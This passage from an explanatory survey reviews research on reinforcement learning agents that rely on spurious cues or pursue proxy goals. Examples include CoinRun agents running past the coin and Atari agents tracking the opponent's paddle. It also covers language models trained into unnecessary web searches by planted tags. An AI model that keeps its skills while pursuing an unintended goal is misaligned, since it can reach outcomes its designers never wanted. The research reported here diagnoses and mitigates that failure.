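The researchers tested this in small mazes where the agent has to fetch a key and open a door. In training, the door's colour always matched its position, with red for north, green for centre and blue for south. In the test, all keys and doors were grey. One agent trained on the unaltered mazes. A second trained on mazes with added false doors in the same colour as the real one, so that only the colour revealed the right route. A third trained with grey keys and doors from the start. The table gives average regrets, where the largest possible regret is 1.

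| Agent | Regret in training | Recognition regret in the test | Decision regret in the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Saw the maze unchanged | 0.002 | 0.264 | 0.647 |
| Could rely only on colour | 0.070 | 0.607 | 0.230 |
| Saw only grey keys and doors | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

The first two agents failed about equally badly, but for different reasons. The first treated a familiar maze in a new colour as a new maze. The second had learned features for colour and little else, so retraining its decision-making part didn't help much. This distinction is approximate because results for the first agent varied widely.

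Hüyük and colleagues got a clearer result from a version of Pong that they made fully predictable, with an added progress bar that counted frames. An agent that saw only this bar played almost perfectly in training, because it could learn which move to make at each moment. When the game began from a new position, the agent failed almost completely, with a recognition regret of 0.737. An agent that saw both the bar and the game also did badly from new positions, but nearly all of its regret came from decisions. Its network still represented the ball and paddles well enough to play, but the agent did not base its actions on that information.

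Cutting the number of feature channels, to leave less room for over-specific features, did not improve the first maze agent overall. Its decision regret fell, but its recognition regret rose because the network kept the colour and lost the door's position. The colour summarised the training mazes as well as the position did.

### What exploration and varied data can repair

Some failures come from missing experience. In *On the Importance of Exploration for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Kolter and Raileanu (2023) trained agents to cross a five-by-five grid from one corner and then tested them from another. The agents stored a separate value for every square and action, so they could not rely on the wrong features. An agent that explored only by making occasional random moves learned the training route quickly but often did badly from the new corner, while one that sought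 out actions it had seldom tried reliably found the best route from both.

Exploration can also break a spurious correlation. *Training on Irrelevant States Implies Data Augmentation* (Weltevrede, Horsch and colleagues, 2024) describes a cross-shaped grid in which the agent starts at the end of one arm and has to reach the centre. Each of the four starting points had its own background colour. An agent that went straight to the centre saw each colour with only one best action, and it failed when the background turned white. When every training game began with a random number of exploratory steps, the agent saw every colour with every best action and learned to ignore the background.

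More exploration isn't always better. Exploratory moves often lead to places where the agent's value estimates are poor, and training on wrong values can create new spurious correlations. In a larger grid of four rooms, Weltevrede and colleagues compared their method with one that kept exploring throughout training. The second method covered more of the environment but did worse in new rooms, and its value estimates were less accurate.

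Exploration also can't break a correlation that holds wherever the agent goes, so someone has to change the environment or the data. In the two-cue example, no action makes z differ from x. A CoinRun agent could explore all of its training levels and still find every coin at the far end.

Rebalancing the training data can work well when the data already contain some exceptions. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) describes a robot that learned from demonstrations, rather than reward, to pull books from a shelf. In the demonstrations, a white background usually went with pulling horizontally. The robot often pulled horizontally even when another book lay on top, and that book then fell. Its success rate rose from 44% to 84% after researchers identified the demonstrations responsible and rebalanced the data.

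Extra data can also mislead an agent. In a Pong experiment in *Confounding Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), an agent that could see only its nearby surroundings learned from the games of an expert that saw the whole screen. The expert chose its shots based partly on the opponent's position. Because the learner couldn't see that position, shots to the centre looked more effective than they were, and adding the expert's games made learning worse.

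Other remedies change the network or its inputs. Bertoin and Rachelson (2022), in *Local Feature Swapping for Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, randomly swapped neighbouring positions in the network's last feature maps during training, which improved results on new Procgen levels. This discourages the network from memorizing exact layouts, but it disturbs causes as well as correlates. In *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2025), the designers of a pole-balancing agent gave its policy the four relevant inputs and withheld eight spurious ones. That removes the problem, but only if the designers know which inputs are spurious.

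In *Spurious Tool Use*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train language models that could search the web or run Python code. In one experiment, they put a tag resembling a web-index label on all 500 factual questions in the training set and on none of the 500 maths questions. When they later added the tag to school maths problems, the model searched the web on 40.1% of them, compared with 0.9% without the tag. Its accuracy was 83.0% with the tag and 84.4% without, so a reward for correct answers would do little to discourage these searches.

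This effect depended on more than the correlation. Programming tags on the maths questions did not lead to a similar rise in Python use on factual ones. The model had made little progress on the maths questions, and Yang and colleagues suggest that a shortcut forms only for a tool the model has learned to use well. Programming tags on the factual questions raised unnecessary searches by at most 3.5 percentage points, so it also mattered that the original tag already suggested searching. That prior association may be comparable to the larger scale of z in the two-cue example, since both favour one cue from the start.

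The researchers then had another language model judge each tool call and subtracted 0.5 from the reward for every call it judged unnecessary. With this penalty, the model searched on only 0.2% of the tagged school maths problems. The penalty worked because the judge could identify when a question needed a search, which the original reward did not measure. For most trained agents, nobody has such a judge or even a list of the cues that occurred together in training. To find out which cues an agent relies on, researchers have to test it on cases where those cues occur separately.

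## Tests of which features an agent uses

To look for the cues an agent relies on, researchers can map which pixels of a frame most affect the network's output, or they can change the game so that cues that used to occur together no longer do, and see whether the agent still plays well. A map is quick to make and requires no prior guess about the agent's strategy. But when it highlights two cues that always occur together, it doesn't show what the agent uses each one for.

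### Maps of influential pixels

The maps that pointed to the scoreboard in Sonic were saliency maps. To make one, Greydanus, Koul and colleagues (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, blurred a small patch of the current frame, ran the network again and recorded how much its action scores changed. If u is the list of action scores for the original frame and u′ is the list after blurring around pixel (i, j), the saliency of that pixel is

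S(i, j) = ½ ‖u − u′‖²

or half the sum of the squared changes. Suppose that blurring the ball in Pong changes the score for up from 2.0 to 1.2 and the score for down from 1.0 to 1.4. The saliency at the ball is then ½(0.64 + 0.16) = 0.4. Repeating this for patches all over the frame produces the map. The researchers chose a blur because a grey square would hide the ball but add edges of its own, and the network might respond to those.

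Researchers built an agent that plays well for the wrong reason to test whether saliency maps could expose it. They encoded a strong "expert" agent's preferred action in a few "hint pixels" at the top of each game frame, then trained a second agent to predict that action from the frames. They trained a control agent the same way, but gave its hint pixels random values so that it had to rely on the rest of the frame. Both kinds of agent reached at least human-level scores, and the researchers couldn't tell them apart by watching them play. The saliency maps clearly distinguished them in all three games tested.

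The saliency maps also helped people with no expertise. Thirty-one students watched clips of both agents playing Breakout and said which had the more robust strategy. At first, 48% chose the agent that relied on hints and 36% correctly chose the control. After they watched the same clips with saliency maps added, 26% chose the agent that relied on hints and 58% chose the control.

This map was easy to interpret because the hint pixels sat in a part of the screen that no ordinary strategy would use. A map is harder to interpret when it highlights an object that belongs to the game, or fails to highlight one. In Pong, the map for one strong agent showed little besides the agent's own paddle while the ball approached. Greydanus and colleagues concluded that the agent had learned a precise series of moves that worked against this particular opponent. They may be right, but they didn't test this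 by changing the opponent. The agent also had a memory, and the method blurred only the current frame, so the network could have worked out the ball's path from earlier frames.

Saliency maps are more useful for suggesting what to test than for explaining an agent's behavior. In Ms. Pac-Man, maps of several partly trained agents suggested that they tracked the corridors and ignored the ghosts. This led researchers to check the reward, and they noticed that the agents lost nothing when a ghost caught them. In *Exploratory Not Explanatory*, Atrey, Clary and Jensen (2019) reviewed how researchers use saliency maps and found that the resulting explanations were often subjective and impossible to falsify. After testing some of these explanations in Atari games, they recommended using the maps as an exploratory tool.

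### The opponent's paddle in Pong

In *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024) found that Pong agents were using the opponent's paddle to work out where the ball was. Their saliency maps, like those of many Pong agents, highlighted the ball and both paddles, as one would expect if the agents were tracking the ball and aiming past the opponent.

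They noticed this while studying a different kind of agent, called a SCoBot. It receives a list of objects and their positions instead of an image, and computes relations between them, such as distances. It then chooses an action with a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that a person can read. In one Pong position, the SCoBot chose its move from the vertical distance between the two paddles and largely ignored the ball.

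An agent can judge the ball's height from the opponent's paddle because the built-in opponent follows the ball up and down with a small delay. In 100,000 frames of random play, the heights of the ball and the opponent's paddle had a correlation of 99.6%. The ball also flickers on the screen, so the paddle may be the more reliable cue.

The researchers then hid the opponent's paddle while the opponent kept playing. Both the SCoBots and the agents that learned from pixels dropped to roughly the level of random play. But hiding the paddle also makes the picture unfamiliar, which could disrupt an agent for other reasons. The "lazy enemy" version of Pong leaves the paddle visible. The opponent returns the ball and then stays still until the agent has hit it back, so the paddle no longer follows the ball on its way to the agent.

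In *HackAtari*, Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues (2024) tested agents trained with PPO on the original game. Their average score, points won minus points lost in a game to 21, fell from 16.0 on the original to −12.6 on the lazy version. Agents trained on the lazy version from the start scored 18.1, so PPO can learn to play it well. Together with the decision tree, these results are good evidence that the original agents relied on the opponent's paddle to locate the ball. The saliency map correctly showed that the paddle affected their actions, but not how.

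The researchers easily fixed the problem in SCoBots by deleting the opponent from the list of objects and training new agents, which played well whether or not the opponent's paddle was visible. In ordinary Pong these agents scored 17.5, compared with 17.2 for SCoBots with the full list, so the training reward provided almost no incentive to use one strategy over the other. This fix is not available for agents that learn from pixels, because they have no object list to edit. Adding a reward for keeping the agent's own paddle level with the ball also prevented SCoBots from relying on the opponent.

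### Making the games easier

If an agent does badly on a harder version of a game, the added difficulty may be the cause, since people would probably do worse too. Difficulty can't explain why an agent does badly on an easier version. For example, an agent that can get a chicken across a road full of moving cars should also be able to do it when the cars have stopped.

Blüml, Tatai and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence*, ran this kind of test on 17 Atari games with 32 variations (the text gives 30 at one point, but the full list has 32). The games' source code is not public, so they changed the games by overwriting values in the console's memory during play. For lazy Pong, they found the value that stores the ball's horizontal speed and, whenever it showed the ball moving towards the agent, reset the opponent's vertical position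 to its previous value. *JAXtari* (2026) instead rebuilds the games from scratch so that researchers can edit the rules directly.

The study compared six learning algorithms. Four, DQN, C51, MDQN and i-DQN, estimate the value of each action and usually choose the action with the highest value. The other two, PPO and IMPALA, train a policy directly. Agents trained for 200 million frames on the original game, then played 30 games of each version with no further training.

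To compare games with different scoring, the researchers subtracted the score of a random player before calculating the change:

change = [(new score − new random score) − (old score − old random score)] / |old score − old random score|

In Pong, for example, DQN scored 19 on the original game and −15 on the lazy version, while a random player scored −20.6 on both. DQN's margin over random play therefore fell by 86%, from 39.6 to 5.6.

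The table gives average scores on eight of the games, with the original game first and the variation second. The agents' averages leave out the best and worst quarter of results. The last column gives scores for the people in the study, who had only a few minutes of practice.

| Game and change | DQN | i-DQN | MDQN | PPO | IMPALA | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong, lazy opponent | 19 → −15 | 19 → −18 | 20 → −16 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
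| Boxing, player coloured red | 92 → −2 | 96 → −2 | 95 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| Breakout, paddle and ball coloured red | 123 → 4 | 259 → 8 | 284 → 15 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| Space Invaders, shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 3,225 → 1,037 | 6,183 → 820 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |
| Ms. Pac-Man, different maze | 4,232 → 602 | 3,667 → 328 | 3,961 → 1,412 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
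| Frostbite, ice blocks aligned and still | 5,431 → 198 | 6,198 → 0 | 8,349 → 28 | 301 → 9 | 281 → 0 | 1,373 → 7,540 |
| Seaquest, no enemies | 5,916 → 268 | 6,336 → 1,134 | 18,170 → 1,392 | 1,836 → 0 | 951 → 0 | 2,626 → 12,192 |
| Kangaroo, no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 14,269 → 15 | 13,588 → 81 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |

Every algorithm did significantly worse across the full set of variations. IMPALA held up best, but its scores still fell by more than half on 10 of the 15 variations that people also played. The change to Space Invaders is so small that players often don't notice it, but DQN lost about 90% of its margin over random play, while PPO lost less than a fifth.

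Some variations did not hurt performance. Turning all the blocks in Breakout red hardly changed PPO's score, and changing the playable character in Asterix raised IMPALA's score from 3,543 to 240,218. In Freeway, the result depended on where the cars had stopped. MDQN made 40 crossings in one arrangement and almost none in another, while IMPALA made 11 in the first and 35 in the second. Some agents may have learned to wait for a car to pass, and kept waiting when the car was stopped.

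IMPALA's scores on the variations were still, on average, above those of expert human players on the original games. No experts played the variations, so this doesn't show that IMPALA would beat an expert who was also playing the easier version. Blüml and colleagues suggest that the way IMPALA collects and corrects its training data makes it more robust, but they did not test this.

Drops in score on modified Atari games have been described as evidence that agents consistently rely on shortcuts. A drop does show that the policy depended on something that changed, but it usually doesn't show what. In Pong, there is independent evidence about which cue the policy used. In Boxing, colour is an obvious candidate, but a policy could fail with a red player either because it used the old colour to find its own boxer or because the new colour disrupted the rest of its processing.

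### Did people have an unfair advantage?

To check that the changes made the games easier, the researchers recruited people online to play 15 of the games, deliberately avoiding professional gamers. Each person practised one original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for a score for 15 minutes, and then played a variation of it for another 15. The researchers kept 128 of the 160 people who completed the study, excluding those who had stopped playing properly or had technical trouble.

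People scored higher on 13 of the 15 variations, and much higher on 11 of them. Their scores fell slightly in Bank Heist, where the variation also added police cars that constantly chase the player, and fell more in Ms. Pac-Man with a new maze. The researchers suggest that the Ms. Pac-Man players were tired or had learned routes that suited only the old maze. If they had learned such routes, then people also overfit to a maze, though they lost a much smaller share of their score than the agents did.

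The human players already understood roads, ladders and enemies, and they knew that a boxer who changes colour is still the same boxer. The study also gave them instructions. The sample page for Freeway includes the goal, the controls and the fact that all the cars have stopped in the modified version. An agent has to infer the goal from pixels and reward. But the agents trained for 200 million frames, about 39 days of play at the console's normal speed, while the people played for less than half an hour before the variation.

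People's prior knowledge makes the study a poor comparison of how well people and agents learn from the same information. It matters less when testing whether a variation is harder than the original game, because the study compares each person's score on the variation with their score on the original. If someone who understands the game does better with the enemies removed, removing them probably hasn't made the game harder.

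But the order of play weakens even this comparison. People always played the variation last, when they had the most practice, and they could keep learning as they played, while the agents' networks were fixed. Some of the improvement could therefore have come from practice. A second group that played the original game again in the last session would have shown how much. The groups were also small, averaging eight or nine people per game, and scores varied widely. In the easier version of Frostbite, the 95% confidence interval for the average score ran from 1,369 to 15,306.

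The percentages can also mislead readers about skill. People improved in lazy Pong but still lost by an average of 12 points, while IMPALA won by 6. In Breakout with a red paddle and ball, people scored 10, while IMPALA scored 76 even after its score dropped by three quarters.

Training new agents on a changed game gives a comparison that doesn't depend on people. In the first HackAtari experiments, Delfosse and colleagues trained PPO agents on some of the variations from the start, as they had done with lazy Pong. In Ms. Pac-Man, the original agents' score fell from 2,312 to 456 when the maze changed, while agents trained on the changed version scored 2,228. In a version of Boxing where the player can punch with only one arm, the original agents' score fell from 90.9 to 1.9, while agents trained on that version scored 82.2. PPO could learn good policies for these variations, but the policies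 it learned on the original games performed poorly on them.

The result was different in Kangaroo, where the player is a mother kangaroo who can climb to rescue her joey or earn points by punching monkeys. PPO agents scored 0 on the easier version, which removes the monkeys and falling coconuts, even when they had trained on it from the start. They probably never climbed far enough to find a reward, whereas people knew from the instructions to head for the joey. A score of 0 on this version is therefore weak evidence that agents trained on the original game relied on a misleading visual cue. Removing the enemies in Seaquest raises a similar problem, because shooting them is a major source of points.

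### Agents that receive a list of objects

SCoBots lost only about 20% of their score across the variations, the smallest drop of any agent that Blüml and colleagues tested. They lost less than 30% on 9 of the 15 variations in the human study. Giving an agent objects instead of raw pixels makes many colour changes irrelevant. When the player in Boxing turned red, the score of the PPO agent trained on ordinary images fell from 99 to −1, while an agent that saw only plain shapes marking the objects scored 96 in both versions.

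Changes to the rules or the layout were harder for these agents. All of them scored 0 in Kangaroo without dangers, and most still did much worse in games where the change affected play. An agent given a list of objects still has to learn which ones matter, and the first SCoBots followed the wrong paddle in Pong. *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes objects relative to one another instead of by their absolute positions, and tests this approach on HackAtari versions of Atari games. Relative positions may help when a layout shifts, but the misleading cue in Pong was itself a relative position, the distance between the paddles.

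The format of the input can still affect which cue an agent learns. In lazy Pong, two agents that saw the objects, including the opponent's paddle, against a blank background scored 12, while the agent trained on ordinary images scored −15. Perhaps removing the background made the ball easier to detect, much as doubling one input favoured it in the two-cue example. The two agents also trained for only 40 million frames, so the background may not be the only reason for the difference.

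The remedy requires someone to supply the objects. In the SCoBot experiments, Delfosse and colleagues read them almost perfectly from the console's memory. When they randomly hid 5% of the objects and added errors of about three pixels to their positions, object-based agents with a neural network learned about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. A camera on a real robot could make errors that are harder to handle. The person who edits the list must also know which objects to remove, and nobody had suspected that the Pong paddle was a problem until the decision tree revealed it.

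### Unnecessary searches by language models

It is much easier to separate two cues in a text prompt than in a video game, because a researcher can ask the same question with and without a particular phrase. Yang and colleagues, who planted a web-index tag that later made a language model search the web for help with school maths, used this method to measure how strongly the model relied on each cue. For a tool that the question does not require, the measure is

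Δ = (share of questions with tool calls when the cue is present) − (share when it is absent)

For the web-index tag on school maths problems, Δ was 39.2 percentage points. The wording of the tag alone had little effect, since adding the tag raised searches by only 1.4 points in a model trained on the same questions without tags.

In separate training runs, the researchers attached two other cues to the factual questions in the same way. One was a tag with the word "reference", and the other was an instruction to put the final answer inside answer tags. The table gives the rise in searches on two sets of maths questions, in percentage points.

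| Cue in training | School maths | Harder maths |
|---|---|---|
| Web-index tag | 39.2 | 19.9 |
| "Reference" tag | 20.1 | 7.7 |
| Answer-format instruction | 9.5 | 21.7 |

The answer-format instruction is the most worrying of the three, because real prompts often contain instructions like it. It also seemed to do more than trigger searches. The model's accuracy on school maths was 81.6% with the instruction and 93.4% without it. Even if every extra search had led to a wrong answer, the extra searches would account for only 9.5 points of the 11.8-point gap.

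Yang and colleagues then reduced the correlation in training by adding the answer-format instruction to some maths questions as well. When 20% of the questions with the instruction were maths and the rest were factual, the instruction still raised searches by 8.4 points on school maths and 11.7 on harder maths. When 30% were maths, the effect disappeared on both sets. The exact threshold is uncertain, because the researchers tested only this cue and did one training run for each split.

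It is also unclear whether a shortcut forms only for a tool that the model uses well. During training, accuracy rose from about 45% to 75% on factual questions but stayed between 45% and 50% on maths. Even the tags that had worked for search did not clearly trigger Python when the researchers attached them to maths questions. This fits the idea, but factual questions and maths differ in many other ways. A better test would be to train the model until it also improved at maths, then check whether the programming tags began to trigger Python.

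The penalty for unnecessary calls worked for all three cues, leaving a rise of at most 0.3 points. The judge model counted a call as necessary only if a competent model could not answer the question without it. Accuracy on maths did not fall. The published results with the penalty cover only maths questions, where a search was never needed, so they don't show whether the model also became less likely to search when it should.

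In all of these experiments, the researchers trained one fairly small model, with 7 billion parameters, on 1,000 questions for 30 steps, using cues they had chosen and attached artificially. The experiments show that training on reward can create such shortcuts, but not how often it does so in larger models trained on ordinary data.

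## Competent agents that pursue the wrong goal

When someone moves the coin in CoinRun, a trained agent still jumps over lava, avoids monsters and reaches the far wall, but it often leaves the coin behind. Researchers now call this kind of failure **goal misgeneralization**. The agent stays competent in a new situation but acts as if it were pursuing a **proxy goal**, which called for nearly the same behaviour as the intended goal in training. *Objective Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Koch, Langosco and colleagues, 2021) gave the first explicit demonstrations of such failures. An agent that gets stuck or moves at random has a capability failure instead, as does an Atari agent that wins at Boxing until its boxer turns red and then can no longer play.

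Koch and colleagues argue that an agent that keeps its skills but pursues the wrong goal is potentially more dangerous than one that loses its skills. An incompetent agent can cause accidents, but a competent one can use its abilities to reach states that are arbitrarily bad when judged by the intended goal.

### Coins, gems and keys

Koch and colleagues trained CoinRun agents with PPO on 100,000 levels, with the coin always at the far right. They then tested the agents on new levels with the coin in a random but reachable place. The agents generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level, though they sometimes hit it on the way.

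Because of these accidents, the share of coins an agent collects is hard to interpret by itself. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) trained an agent the same way, and it got the coin on 59.13% of 50,000 test levels. A program that ignored the screen and chose at random among three ways of moving right got it on 55.50%. The trained agent's small advantage may come entirely from avoiding monsters and lava.

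Koch and colleagues also trained agents with the coin in a random place on 1%, 2%, 5% or 10% of the training levels. The more such levels there were, the less often the agents ran past the coin to the end. According to their graph, randomizing the coin's position on 2% of levels cut this failure to roughly a third.

Koch and colleagues suggest that, although reaching the coin and reaching the end of the level fit the training equally well, the agent learned the second goal because "move right" is a simple rule for choosing actions. They saw the same pattern in a maze where a mouse looks for cheese. After training with the cheese always in the top right corner, the mouse went to that corner even when the cheese was elsewhere.

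In another maze, the agent learned to reach a yellow gem that appeared in random places, so it could not rely on position. It then had to choose between a yellow star and a red gem. Apart from occasionally getting stuck, it went for the star, following colour rather than shape. Neither choice is wrong in itself, since nothing in training had indicated whether colour or shape mattered.

In the last demonstration, the proxy was a step towards the reward. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, and opening a chest used up one key. Training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so finding keys was the hard part. In test mazes with twice as many keys as chests, the agent went out of its way to collect every key before opening the last chest, though it needed only half of them. Sometimes it spent the rest of the game trying to reach the keys displayed in its inventory at the top of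 the screen.

### Correct rewards and unintended goals

In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) extended the idea to any learning system. They also required that the system still be capable of the intended task in the new setting, meaning that a little further training or a better prompt would make it do the task well. Otherwise they count the failure as one of capability, even if the system's behaviour fits some other goal.

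In Shah and colleagues' main example, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes from game to game. During training, an expert bot visits them in the right order, and the agent learns to follow it. When the researchers replaced the expert with a bot that takes a wrong order, the agent kept following and kept losing reward, even though its observations included the rewards it had just received. This competent agent did worse than one that stood still or moved at random, which would usually have scored 0 or 1. When the researchers instead flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a capability failure.

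Another example shows that an agent can learn the wrong goal even when its training data contain enough information to identify the intended one. In a small grid world, an agent gets +1 for each apple and −1 when a monster catches it. It can also pick up shields, each of which destroys one monster. One agent trained on 25-step games, in which monsters were almost always present and shields were useful. In 200-step games, it often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields at the expense of apples, although in training it had earned reward for apples and never for shields. Agents trained on 100-step games encountered situations without monsters, and they behaved almost exactly like agents trained on 200-step games.

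Shah and colleagues also found a case without reinforcement learning. They gave Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, ten worked examples of evaluating expressions such as *j* + *o* − 6. In each example, the model asked a user for the values of two unknowns and then answered. When given 6 + 2, which has no unknowns, Gopher asked, "What's 6?" This behaviour was consistent with the goal of asking at least one question before answering.

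### A goal or a habit

Neither group requires the network to represent a goal internally. Koch and colleagues count an agent as having a goal if describing it that way helps predict what it does. A more cautious reading is that the CoinRun agent has only a habit of moving right and the skill to get past obstacles.

An experiment with the wall at the end of the level gives some support to the second reading. Koch and colleagues altered the wall so that the agent could pass through it. An agent aiming for the wall should stop there or come back. In all 114 cases where the agent reached the wall, it kept moving right through it. This rules out the wall as its goal, but an agent with the goal of getting as far right as possible would behave the same way.

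The network's value estimate followed a different proxy from the one its policy followed. The estimate was highest when the agent was just to the left of the wall, and the presence of a coin made no discernible difference to it across 950 images. The agent from the 2020 CoinRun analysis also ran past coins that had moved, although its network contained a feature for coins.

In the final version of their work, Koch and colleagues proposed a formal test. They compare how well two families of explanation account for the agent's path, τ. In the first, the path comes from an "agent" that heads for some particular square, with occasional random moves. In the second, it comes from a "device", a fixed rule that selects a move according to what is directly in front. Starting from even odds, the probability that the path came from an agent is

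p(agent | τ) = p_agent(τ) / [p_agent(τ) + p_device(τ)]

The researchers tested this on paths they had constructed in a grid world. Paths that always led to the old location of the goal were about 8 million times as probable under the first explanation as under the second. For paths that wandered at random until they met a memorized route, the probability that an agent had produced them was about 7%. The test separated the two kinds of failure, but only on artificial examples with a short list of possible goals. Koch and colleagues acknowledge that the calculation quickly becomes intractable in complex environments.

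The test also depends on which explanations it compares. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) argues more generally that goal-directedness measures how well a model fits a system and is not an objective property of the system. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) points out that the formal definition also doesn't specify how low the reward must be for a failure to count. Such a threshold would affect whether a CoinRun agent that still collects 59% of the coins counts as failing.

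Predictable choices between unfamiliar objects are better evidence for something like a goal. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained 108 agents to reach an object of a given shape and colour in a maze, most of them on one object and then another. They then put each agent in mazes with two objects, using 276 different pairs, and recorded which object it reached first. To test whether the choices were consistent, they gave every object a score and predicted the probability of choosing A over B as

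P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score A − score B))

Scores fitted to three quarters of the data predicted the more frequent choice in 89.73% of the remaining pairs. Training had not required the agents to have a consistent ranking of objects they had never been rewarded for reaching. However, a habit of approaching whatever looks most like the old target could also produce such a ranking.

Shape usually influenced these agents' choices more than colour, the opposite of what Koch and colleagues found with the gem. The proxy an agent learns probably depends on details of the images and training. Preferences from the first stage of training also persisted after the second, even for features the second target lacked. Brown and Young used one network design and trained each agent only once, so these preferences may not carry over to other systems.

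### Inside the maze agent

In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) looked for goals inside one of the cheese-seeking networks from the original experiments. The network had been trained on mazes where the cheese was always in the top right 5 by 5 squares. They tested it on about 5,200 mazes with the cheese elsewhere, where the agent at some point had to choose between the routes to the cheese and to the top right corner.

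The agent reached the cheese in 71.4% of these mazes, so "go to the corner" is a poor summary of its behaviour. Three distances predicted with 82.4% accuracy whether it would reach the cheese: the straight-line distance from the cheese to the corner, and the distance from the decision point to the cheese, both in steps and in a straight line. Always guessing that the agent would reach the cheese would have been 71.4% accurate. The agent was more likely to go to the cheese when these distances were short, as they had been in training. Mini and colleagues conclude that it pursues different goals in different contexts.

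They then found that 11 of the 128 channels in a layer about halfway through the network were active at the cheese's location. To test these channels, they replaced their activations with those from another maze. This changed the agent's preferred move at the decision point in 40% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, and in 11% when it was in the same place. The channels therefore affect behaviour mainly, but not only, through the cheese's location.

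Changing just one of the layer's 32,768 activations was often enough to send the agent to a chosen part of the maze. This worked best for places near the usual route to the corner. Moving the cheese itself steered the agent better than changing the activation did, so the network must have other ways to track the cheese.

These experiments show that the network represents a target that the researchers can move, which one would not expect if the agent only had a fixed habit of going up and right. But the channels may represent only where the cheese is, and whether the agent goes there could depend on other parts of the network.

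*Localizing goal misgeneralization in a maze solving policy* gives more support to the interpretation that the agent acts out of habit. It describes a channel in a later layer of the same network that pushes the agent to go up. In mazes like those in training, a high value in this channel almost always meant that the cheese lay upwards. In other mazes this link was much weaker, but the agent still went up about 95% of the time when the value was high.

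The researcher then set the channel to zero in 1,000 mazes with the cheese in the bottom right corner, where going up seldom helps. The agent found the cheese in 52% of them, up from 40% before the change. In this network, some channels track a target while others push the agent in a direction that used to be correct. Calling the result a goal is useful if it predicts where the agent will go, but for this agent the prediction also has to account for the maze's layout.

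### When exceptions are rare

If the proxy goal fails in a few training levels, the reward favours the intended goal, but perhaps too weakly to change what the agent learns. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) shows when this can happen.

Let R be the true goal and V(π; θ) the expected return of policy π on level θ under R, scaled between 0 and 1. A level is **non-distinguishing** if every policy that is optimal for the proxy goal is also optimal for R. In the maze, a level with the cheese in the usual corner is non-distinguishing. A level is **distinguishing** if some policy that is optimal for the proxy falls short of the best possible return under R by more than a constant C. Most levels with the cheese elsewhere are distinguishing.

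Suppose that a share α of training levels are distinguishing, and a larger share β of the levels in deployment. Ordinary training seeks the highest average return, but in practice it stops at a policy within some small margin, ε, of the best. The first theorem states that if α ≤ ε, there is a policy π that is optimal for the proxy goal in deployment and satisfies both

V(π; training) ≥ max V(π′; training) − ε

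V(π; deployment) < max V(π′; deployment) − βC

Here V(π; training) is the average return over training levels, V(π; deployment) is the average over deployment levels, and each maximum is over all policies π′.

If α = 0.01, 1% of training levels distinguish the goals. A policy that always pursues the proxy loses no return on the other 99%. It can lose at most the full return of 1 on each level in the 1%, so its average loss in training is at most 0.01. Training that stops within 0.01 of the best return may therefore stop at this policy.

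Suppose the best possible return is 1 on every level and the proxy policy loses 0.8 on each distinguishing level. If 1% of training levels are distinguishing, its average return in training is 1 − 0.01 × 0.8 = 0.992. If 95% of deployment levels are distinguishing, its average return in deployment is 1 − 0.95 × 0.8 = 0.24.

The theorem proves only that such a policy can be nearly optimal in training. Another policy with the same training return might pursue the true goal, and which one training finds depends on the network and the learning method. More training could reduce ε, but the theorem would still apply until ε fell below the share of distinguishing levels.

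### Training on the worst levels

Abdel Sadek and colleagues propose to change what training optimizes. Instead of averaging over a fixed mix of levels, a second program, the selector, chooses levels where the agent's regret is high, meaning that it does much worse than it could. On level θ, the expected regret is

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ)

where the maximum is again over all policies. For a mix of levels Λ, G(π; Λ) is the average regret. The agent looks for a policy that makes the worst-case regret as small as possible, an objective called minimax expected regret:

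minimize over π: max over Λ of G(π; Λ)

In the example above, the proxy policy has an average regret of only 0.008 on the training levels because distinguishing levels are rare in the original mix. If a selector chooses only distinguishing levels, the average regret rises to 0.8.

The second theorem states that if a policy's worst-case regret is within ε of the smallest possible, then

V(π; deployment) ≥ max V(π′; deployment) − ε

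whatever the shares α and β. The proof is short. The theorem assumes that the policy can observe which level it is in, so a single policy could in principle play every level optimally. The smallest possible worst-case regret is therefore zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε on every mix of levels, including the one in deployment. With ε = 0.01, the proxy policy in the example is ruled out by a wide margin.

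Regret is a better target for the selector than low return. In a maze where walls cut off the cheese, every policy gets a return of 0, so regret is also 0. A selector that minimizes return could keep choosing such mazes, which teach the agent nothing, while one that maximizes regret would not favor them. Abdel Sadek and colleagues show that, for this reason, maximizing the worst-case return can leave goal misgeneralization in place.

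The guarantee relies on the strong assumptions that the selector can produce the kinds of level that occur in deployment and that the reward is correct on them. If the agent can't observe everything about the level, some regret may be unavoidable, which weakens the bound. The theorem also doesn't show that any training method will find a policy with low worst-case regret. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) describes a related guarantee that holds only if the agent and the selector reach a Nash equilibrium.

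### The grid-world experiments

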